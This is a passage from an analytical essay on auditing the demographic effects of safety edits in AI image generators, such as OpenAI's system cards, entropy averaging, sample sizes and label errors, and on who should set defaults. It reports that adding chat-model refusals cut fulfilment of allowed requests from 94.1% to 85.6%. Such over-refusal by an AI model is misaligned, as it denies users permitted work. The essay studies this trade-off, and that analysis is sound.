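A separate test covers prompts for which OpenAI expects particular attributes, such as "the founding fathers" and "a stereotypical Indian person". The share of pictures with those attributes rose from 92% to 97%. The newer system therefore showed more variety where the prompt left room for it and less where it didn't, a combination that Gemini lacked in 2024. OpenAI doesn't list the prompts or say how many there were, so the test may have left out harder cases, such as samurai or Vikings.

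Comparing DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of a safety edit. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model that ChatGPT calls as a separate tool, whereas GPT-4o generates images itself by a different method. They also differ in training and safeguards, and any of these differences could have changed who appears in the images.

### How an average hides the prompts

OpenAI's variety score is Shannon entropy, the 0-to-1 measure of evenness that Huang and colleagues used. For *k* groups with shares *p*, it is

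*H* = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *k*

For the 79% men and 21% women in GPT-4o's pictures of single people, this gives 0.74. OpenAI reports 0.27.

The likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. Consider two imaginary models, each tested on ten prompts with 20 pictures per prompt:

| | Pictures | Men overall (%) | Entropy of all pictures | Average entropy per prompt |
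|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Eight prompts give only men, two give only women | 80 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Model B | Every prompt gives 16 men and 4 women | 80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Someone who asks Model A for a doctor 20 times gets 20 people of the same sex, while Model B gives the same user a mix of men and women. Across all users, the two models produce the same share of men.

GPT-4o seems closer to Model A. Only 46% of its single-person prompts produced both sexes in 20 tries, so the other 54% had an entropy of 0. For the average to reach 0.27, the mixed prompts must average about 0.59, roughly a 17-to-3 split. The card doesn't explain the averaging, but all 12 of its entropy figures, for sex, race and skin tone, are lower than those calculated from the overall shares. Averaging over prompts would produce this, since it can never give a higher figure than pooling the pictures.

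The share of prompts that give a mixed result can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how even the mix is. If a prompt produces a woman 10% of the time, a set of 20 pictures has an 88% chance of including at least one woman. The prompt would then count as mixed, just like one that produces equal numbers of women and men.

### From mostly female to 86% male

In 2023, OpenAI described the people in DALL·E 3's pictures as disproportionately female. In the 2025 figures, the person is male in 86% of the same product's single-person pictures. Both can be true because they are based on different prompts and probably on different versions of the system.

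The 2023 statement drew on pictures that early users had requested. Some of those users presumably asked for women, so the data reflect explicit requests as well as the model's defaults. The 2025 test used prompts that didn't specify the person's sex. Even without explicit requests, a different mix of subjects can reverse the result. Suppose a system shows women in 10% of its pictures of workers and 90% of its fashion portraits. Women make up 74% of the people shown if 80% of requests are for fashion portraits, but 14% if only 5% are.

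Small changes in prompt wording also affect the results. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The results of outside studies of DALL·E 3 differ just as widely. One found that the model depicted critical care physicians mostly as women, and another found that it depicted "a successful person" only as a man.

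The choice of prompts seems a better explanation for the shift to 86% men than a possible change in version. The 2023 statement describes DALL·E 3 before OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting instructions, but that tuning was meant to add variety, so it is unlikely to have caused the shift unless it failed or OpenAI later weakened it. OpenAI could check by running both sets of prompts on both versions.

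### How many pictures an audit needs

Suppose women's true share is 14% before an edit and 21% after it, the same difference as in OpenAI's table. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each side needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1659) / 0.0049 ≈ 460

independent pictures. A change half as large, from 14% to 17.5%, would need about 1,700.

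Independence is hard to achieve when several pictures come from the same prompt. If "a plumber" has produced 19 men, the twentieth picture adds little information about other prompts. With *m* pictures per prompt and a correlation of ρ between pictures from the same prompt, an auditor who wants to generalise to new prompts has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 pictures per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 10.5, so each side needs about 4,800 pictures from roughly 240 prompts.

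Using the same prompts and seeds before and after the edit can reduce these numbers a lot. Suppose that in 100 pairs of pictures, the number showing women rises from 14 to 21. If seven pictures changed from a man to a woman and none changed the other way, a result that lopsided would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time. If 12 changed from a man to a woman and five changed back the other way, the probability is 14%, so the same seven-point rise is much weaker evidence. Pairing works only if the edit leaves most pictures recognisably similar, which rules out comparing DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o in this way.

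OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts it used, so readers can't tell whether the rise from 14% to 21% is larger than chance would produce. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of several generations of image models, gives a margin of error of 9.8 points for each occupation on each model, which is the margin for 100 pictures split evenly. With samples that small, the share for one occupation would have to move by about 14 points between versions to stand out from chance.

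### Errors in the labels

Most audits use software to sort faces by sex and race, and its mistakes carry over into the results. Let *p* be the true share of women, *a* the proportion of women that the software labels correctly and *b* the proportion of men. The measured share is then

measured = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 97%, a true 14% is measured as 16.2% and a true 21% as 22.7%. The measured change is 6.6 points instead of 7, which is a tolerable error. An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can also solve the equation for *p*.

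Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested this kind of correction in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, using generated faces that people had labelled by hand. Software that classified the faces by sex with about 97% accuracy misjudged one sex's share by 4.98% of its true value, and the correction reduced the error to 0.62%. The researchers point out that an earlier debiasing study had reported an improvement of only 2.35%, smaller than the uncorrected error.

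Classification errors distort estimates of a group's share more when the group is rare. Suppose 2% of the people in a set of pictures belong to a group, and the software recognises 90% of them but also wrongly assigns 3% of everyone else to the group. It would then put the group's share at 4.7%. If an edit removed the group altogether, the software would still report 3%.

In a before-and-after audit, some of these errors cancel out if the software makes the same mistakes on both sets of pictures. The mistakes can differ if the edit changes people's ages, their hair or the style of the pictures, or if it involves training the model against a classifier, as Shen and colleagues did.

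Accuracy figures for race are also somewhat suspect. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that FairFace, a widely used classifier, and CLIP were 95–96% accurate on race, while DeepFace was 88% accurate. The researchers prompted image models for, say, "a group of three Black women" and treated the requested race as the correct label. Such faces are probably more typical of their group than the faces a model generates for "a doctor", and so easier to classify. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) gives a lower figure for FairFace's accuracy on race, 90%.

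A race label usually counts as "correct" if it matches what other people perceived. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that FairFace's Latino and Southeast Asian categories overlap visually with neighbouring groups. OpenAI's table uses the same seven categories as FairFace and has 0% Southeast Asian people in every column. Perhaps neither system drew any, or perhaps they were labelled East Asian. Girrbach and colleagues, whose classifier reached 87.4% on race and 97.2% on sex, also cite low agreement among people judging race.

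A generated person has no ancestry or gender identity, so labels for these can only describe how the person looks. Measuring appearance is reasonable if the concern is what viewers see, but Dai and colleagues found that nationality, disability, sexual orientation and social class mostly couldn't be identified from pictures. For those attributes, their software judge labeled more than 70% of the neutral images "neither", so a low rate of stereotypes wouldn't mean that the model had avoided them.

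Even for readable attributes, the size of a result can depend on the judge. One of Dai and colleagues' two judges found the stereotype in 52.5% of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures, and the other found it in 37.0%. The judges gave opposite answers for only 0.8% of pictures, and the gap came mostly from the second judge answering "neither" more often. Both stereotype rates are higher than they would be for ordinary prompts, because the researchers kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype.

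Pictures without a clear face also make bias harder to measure. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, labelled 6,000 pictures by hand and couldn't determine the person's sex in 12.48% of them. Of the seven automatic detectors they then tested, one version of CLIP, designed to skip doubtful pictures, threw out 80.9% of the clear ones and overestimated a model's bias by 26.95%.

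Part of that overestimate may come from the bias score itself, which averages this quantity over all prompts:

|men − women| / (men + women)

The score can't be negative, so chance differences in either direction raise it. A model with exactly even odds would average about 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and about 0.38 with four, which is roughly how many pictures remain after discarding 80% of the 20. Lyu and colleagues' own detector first checks for a single clear face, then uses CLIP to classify the person's sex. Its results differed from the human labels by 0.47% to 1.23%.

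### Looking for unlisted changes

All these methods measure only the attributes that the auditor thought to list. An auditor studying Swiss lawyers, for example, would not have listed snow. Open-ended methods try to find changes in unlisted attributes automatically.

*OpenBias* (2024), an early example for images, uses a language model to propose ways the pictures might be skewed, based on a set of captions, and a second model to check by answering questions about the generated pictures. It can only find skews that the captions suggest. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that its detector, which starts from the pictures, was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. But the test included details that OpenBias wasn't designed to detect, such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos. It also used pictures that people had selected because they clearly showed the target bias, so a real audit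 would be harder.

Other methods search for prompts that reveal a model's defaults. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write prompts, keeps those that produce the narrowest range of pictures, and varies them over many rounds. It measures the range by comparing the pictures with a list of different ways to interpret the prompt. For "a photo of a nurse", this comparison showed that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made mostly black-and-white pictures and FLUX often added a face mask. A language model also writes the list of interpretations, so the image model's defaults are measured against what a language model generates as plausible.

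Plitsis and colleagues' search looks for ordinary-sounding prompts that produce as many men, or as many women, as possible. They tried it on a version of Stable Diffusion debiased with Shen and colleagues' method. Prompts written by people gave 49% men, but the search found prompts that gave 76%. When it searched for prompts that favour women, the highest share it reached was 42%, so the remaining skew was towards men. These worst cases don't indicate what a typical user would see. The search also needs access to the model's internal activity, so it can't be used on most commercial systems.

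*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) may offer the most suitable method for a before-and-after audit. The method captions two sets of pictures, asks a language model what distinguishes them, and uses CLIP to rank the suggestions by how well they separate the sets. The paper uses it to compare two versions of Stable Diffusion. Given pictures from before and after an edit, it could identify a difference that nobody had thought to check for, such as snow.

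*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a full audit of this kind for text. The original and edited models receive the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two models. Another language model then receives that description with new, unlabeled answers from both models and scores how well each answer fits it.

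Testing many proposals brings false alarms. If an edit affected none of 20 unrelated attributes, and each test had a 5% chance of error, at least one would still appear to change 64% of the time. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × *k* / *m*

and accepts the first *k* differences. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted differences should then be false.

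The method was first tested on a model secretly given one of 36 personas, and it recovered the persona in every run. It was then applied to real edits, including one that changed ten facts in a Llama model, some of them about Albania. After that edit, the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm. A conventional test that measured only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had found almost no change.

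The other edit was meant to make a model forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, the audit confirmed none of 135 proposed differences. On prompts to complete sentences about people and things, it confirmed about 10 of 50, though the differences were small. The edited model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or made up facts. An auditor using only the first set of prompts would have found no side effects.

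## Disclosing defaults and deciding who sets them

Outside auditors have to infer what a safety edit did from the model's outputs, but the developer already knows what it changed and could publish it. Developers publish a fair amount about how they want a model to behave and how often they block harmful content, but much less about what users get instead.

### What outsiders can read

Some companies show rewritten prompts to programmers but not to ordinary users. OpenAI's programming interface returns the rewritten prompt in a field called "revised_prompt", as Popular AI notes. Google's interface also returned the rewritten prompt for Imagen 4 when Urman and colleagues ran their tests.

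xAI has withdrawn this access. Urman and colleagues had planned to include its image system in WORLDVIEW, but around March 2026, before they started collecting data from it, xAI's interface began returning an empty string in place of the rewritten prompt. The company still rewrites prompts, so the edit continues but outsiders can no longer read it. This also means that WORLDVIEW covers only systems that were open enough to study. The others could be better or worse.

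xAI has been more open about its chatbot. Both xAI and Anthropic have published system prompts, and Grok's helped outsiders connect its changed answers to particular instructions. But a system prompt doesn't reveal what a model learned in training. Nobody could have discovered Grok 4's habit of searching for Elon Musk's posts by reading its prompt.

Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a developer wants its model to behave, which can differ from how the released model behaves. For example, someone who read only OpenAI's guidelines for DALL·E 3 would have expected better pictures than users received.

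### OpenAI's image cards since 2025

A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. In its March 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI reported the sex, race and skin tone of the people in the generated pictures. It planned to reduce the skew in these traits by adding more diverse examples to later training, and chose two measures of variety to track its progress on gender. OpenAI didn't report either measure in its next two image cards.

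| Release | Document | Demographic results | Refusals of allowed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | System card | Sex, race, skin tone | Measured |
| GPT Image 1.5, December 2025 | Launch post | None | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | System card | None | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | System card | None | None |

OpenAI's December 2025 post, *The new ChatGPT Images is here*, is mainly about editing, speed and legible text. OpenAI seems not to have published a separate card for that version, since the next card apparently links to the launch post when it mentions the earlier safeguards. Images 2.6 followed in November 2026. On its *Deployment safety* page, OpenAI says that model's card covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, but does not mention demographics.

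Without the missing figures, outsiders can't check whether the planned training worked. Their absence doesn't mean that the newer models are more skewed, and OpenAI may still run the tests privately. A shift in the default could also affect many images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If 1% of those came from prompts that left one person's sex open, a seven-point shift in the default, like the one between DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o, would change the person's sex in about 2.8 million images a week.

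OpenAI still reports on demographics elsewhere. In November 2026, it released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, and the classifier's card has a section called "Demographic performance" (OpenAI, 2026). The company evidently considers such results suitable for a public safety document, at least for a detector.

Google's 2024 technical report on Imagen 3 also included an evaluation of perceived age, gender and skin tone. But when Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people that year, it didn't explain when the chatbot would vary their demographics.

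### Safe pictures of what?

The newer OpenAI cards contain detailed safety figures that leave out the substitute. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company tested prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and sorted the results into three outcomes. These are the figures for one of the two versions of the model:

| Subject | Safe picture (%) | Unsafe picture blocked (%) | Unsafe picture shown (%) |
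|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 |

People who tried to get a sexual picture therefore usually got nothing, while attempts to get a hateful or forbidden political picture usually produced a different one. OpenAI doesn't describe those pictures. Some may show the requested scene without the offensive part, others may show something unrelated, and some of the prompts may not have led the model to generate anything forbidden.

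OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the "thinking" mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, which applies the safe-completion approach to images. OpenAI tested both modes on the same 3,112 prompts, running them more than once in thinking mode. Before any blocking, 6.7% of the thinking-mode pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to this training, which would mean that the training replaced a forbidden picture with an allowed one for roughly 15 in every 100 of these prompts. The card doesn't describe who or what appears in the replacement pictures.

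The March 2025 card was also more informative about the drawbacks of refusals. On prompts from outside testers, OpenAI measured its image filters with and without refusals by the chat model. Adding the refusals raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered the share of allowed requests that the system fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts meant to reflect real use, both shares changed by only 0.3 points. Readers can use this before-and-after audit of a single edit to debate whether the edit is worthwhile. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 include no such comparison.

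### A disclosure record for one edit

A developer could publish a short record of each edit that lists what it removed, what it substituted, the reference baseline, when the edit applies, the measured side effects, who approved it and how to appeal. The table applies this format to OpenAI's July 2022 change to DALL·E 2, which added words for race and gender to prompts. Much of the information comes from OpenAI's announcement and its spokesperson's later statement to New Scientist.

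| Entry | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The model's own mix of people for the affected prompts | What that mix was |
| Substitute | A race and a gender, added to the prompt as words | The list of words and the probability of each |
| Reference baseline | The world's population | The racial categories and the statistics used |
| When it applies | When a prompt describes a person without giving race or gender | How the system recognised such prompts, and any exceptions |
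| Measured side effects | None; OpenAI reported only that users were 12 times more likely to say the images showed diverse people | Effects on age, clothing, accuracy and image quality, and the percentages behind the 12 |
| Who approved it | Nothing beyond the company's name | The responsible person or team, and their reasons for this baseline |
| How to appeal | No formal route; users could name a race and gender themselves | A way to challenge the rule itself |

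OpenAI disclosed the most about its aim and the least about what someone would need to hold it to account. The edit worked by adding words to prompts, with weights based on the world's population. These were two of the more useful details, and they became public only after users noticed the added words on signs whose text their prompts had left unfinished.

The approval entry helps distinguish official policy from one person's decision. When an employee blocked results in Grok that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, xAI said nobody had approved the change. A log of approvals would have let the company and outsiders check that claim.

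The record also needs dates and the name of the product. Popular AI describes a report by Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben that ChatGPT's instructions in December 2023 gave several ancestries "EQUAL probability" in image descriptions, and that the rule was gone a month later. Baum and Villasenor tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024, so they may have been studying a system without the rule, which could explain why "a successful person" was always a young white man in their pictures. Yet in January 2025, DALL·E 3's programming interface still turned "a family" into five people of five different descents. ChatGPT and the interface may have been following different instructions. Without a dated record for each product, researchers can mistake a change of policy for a contradiction between studies.

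Some methods could fill in part of the record automatically. TRACE, for example, logs each harmful pattern and its substitute, though people would still have to supply the baseline and the reasons for it.

### Objections to publishing

Developers can object that disclosure helps people evade safeguards. This is a good reason to withhold some details, such as a filter's list of blocked words, which would tell people what to avoid, but a poor reason to withhold the demographic effects of an edit. Knowing that a system adds "female" to half of its firefighter prompts doesn't help anyone make a weapon, and a user who wants a male firefighter can already ask for one.

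OpenAI has published an evaluation of its new classifier for finding previously unknown child abuse images, even though evasion of the classifier could do terrible harm. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that publishing the evaluation makes children safer. Platforms had relied on a handful of opaque classifiers, and the published results help them use this one effectively and improve on it. An evaluation can show how well a system works without showing how to evade it. If OpenAI can publish one for this classifier, it is hard to see why information about the sex and race of the people in OpenAI's generated images should be more sensitive.

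Urman and colleagues considered a similar risk, that someone could use their benchmark to reverse-engineer companies' rewriting or to produce stereotyped pictures on purpose. They decided that the benefits outweighed this risk because the companies' systems were already adding the same clichés to millions of images.

Another objection is that hardly anyone reads system cards. Even researchers can miss them, as Choi and colleagues apparently did with DALL·E 3's, so a document on a company's website isn't enough to inform users. Companies can fix this by showing the information where the edit happens, for example by putting the rewritten prompt beside the picture. Auditors, journalists and government buyers would still read the longer record, and a few of them can inform many other people. When xAI emptied one field, it removed itself from the largest study of prompt rewriting.

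The last and most serious objection is that publishing a default doesn't justify it. A company could openly announce that its model will always depict doctors as men, which would be honest but wouldn't make the policy any fairer. The American rules on AI neutrality have this weakness, since a vendor can satisfy part of them by disclosing its slant. Disclosure does make errors easier to find. For example, any outside reader could have pointed out that one posted copy of ChatGPT's instructions counted white people twice. But pointing out an error achieves little unless somebody at the company has to respond.

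When OpenAI began allowing pictures of adult public figures in March 2025, it let them opt out of being depicted, which is something like an appeal. This works because each public figure can decide individually. Finns who object to being depicted in snow have no comparable option, and it isn't obvious who could speak for them.

### Ways of choosing a default

If a user in Finland asks for "a doctor" and says nothing else, somebody or something has to determine the doctor's sex, age, race, clothes and surroundings.

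Letting the developer set defaults is quick and makes one organisation responsible for the result. But a small group of employees, who also have a product to run, then sets the default for users everywhere. With DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting, for example, OpenAI prioritised speed and simplicity over a better score against its own guidelines.

**The user decides in advance.** In its March 2025 card, OpenAI pointed users to personalisation settings and to naming attributes in their prompts. This suits people who know what they want. In a Microsoft Research study summarised by Popular AI, 1,891 participants tried to reproduce target images, and automatic prompt rewriting cut DALL·E 3's measured advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%. But the effect of rewriting depends on the task, and it may well help a user who has only a vague idea.

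Settings also can't help people who don't know that a default exists, and they don't always offer the choice a user wants. One developer requested an image of a child named Kate making pizza with friends. The prompt was rewritten to give every child an ethnicity, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could stay unspecified. Image models also sometimes ignore attributes that users name in their prompts.

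A chatbot could ask the Finnish user whether the doctor should be a man or a woman. One such question is reasonable, especially for a medical leaflet or a portrait of a real person. But a picture of three people with five open features each would need 15 questions, and most users would give up. The system therefore has to select which features to ask about, and the answers it offers imply which options are normal. When software generates pictures automatically, there may be no user to answer.

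One option is for the default to follow the user's location, which OpenAI described in 2025 as an eventual goal for underspecified prompts. A Finnish user who asked for a picture of a doctor would then not get one set in an American hospital. The simplest method, adding "in Finland" to the prompt, would probably work badly, because naming the country leads the model to add snow and birch trees. A system that used facts about Finnish doctors would work better, but it would still rarely show local minorities. If 90% of a country's people belong to one group and four pictures each follow that mix, all four will show that group about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Location is an even worse guide for political questions, because a chatbot that adopted each country's prevailing view would repeat the government's line wherever the government controls the press.

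The best-known trial of letting the public set a model's rules is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers turned the widely supported rules into a constitution, a list of principles used in training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The organisers then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories on a standard test. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics and had similar political leanings.

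So public input can produce a usable model, and one that was less biased by that measure. It is less suited to settling disputes, because the process favoured statements that different groups of voters agreed on, and defaults are hardest to choose when groups disagree. The organisers also decided whom to invite and how to turn the statements into principles. In a later trial, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from different countries about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't, but the company still decided which changes to make.

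Both trials concerned text. The relevant public is harder to identify for pictures. Urman and colleagues argue that the people whose cultures appear in the pictures should help determine what a fair depiction contains, rather than having researchers specify it from above. Finns, for example, would have a say over pictures of Finland that are mostly made by and shown to other people. That seems right for removing clichés, though Finns will disagree among themselves about what should replace them.

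Governments could set defaults by law. Only a government can make every company comply, including those that would rather publish nothing. But legal wording is slow to change, hard to apply to individual pictures, and can reflect the views of whoever is in power. In the United States, agencies were working with different versions of the same neutrality rule within about 15 months. Requiring companies to publish the measured effects of their safety edits seems safer than dictating those effects, because a government can check a record without deciding how a model should depict a doctor.

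### Four positions on what the default should be

A fair procedure still needs something to choose between, and most of the arguments come down to four positions.

Some people want developers to correct the skew in a model's output. Training data contain more of some groups than others, and a model can exaggerate the difference, so leaving the output alone would spread the distortion. Critics reply that nobody gave the developer a mandate to redesign society, and that the corrected mix may not exist anywhere, which OpenAI admits about its own choices. But the uncorrected mix may not exist anywhere either, since small changes in prompt wording took Stable Diffusion 1.4 from almost no female doctors to a majority. This answers the objection that developers are inventing a mix, but not the objection that they lack a mandate, so the record should include the baseline and the person who approved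 it.

Others would **leave the model unedited**, so that no company adjusts who appears. But an unedited model already reflects many choices, including which websites to collect and which captions to keep. Supporters of this option can accept that no model is neutral and still want fewer adjustments, because each extra layer makes it harder to find the cause of a bad picture. That advantage has to be weighed against defaults as lopsided as the all-female nurses.

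A third group says that models should **follow the facts**. This works for depictions of the Founding Fathers and would have prevented Gemini's worst errors. But for a prompt like "a doctor", the facts don't determine which country, year or definition to use, and a model that reproduces an unequal workforce may make the inequality look natural. Defenders can reply that the facts still rule out many depictions, including DALL·E 3's mostly female critical care physicians.

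The fourth position is to **let users choose**, since a historian and an advertiser want different pictures. But their choices also affect people who had no say, such as patients who see a leaflet whose maker set every doctor to be white and male. Most users may also never change the setting, in which case the developer's default still determines most pictures. Supporters can reply that people have always been free to illustrate their own leaflets, and that a setting at least limits the developer's power over those who use it.

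These positions conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they suit different requests. A user who names an attribute has already chosen it, and historical records show how known figures looked. In the March 2025 card, OpenAI accepted both rules and expected its model to follow a user's stated attributes even when the result is historically inaccurate. The choice between correcting the skew and leaving it alone only has to be made for prompts like "a doctor", where neither the user's request nor the historical record determines how the person should look.
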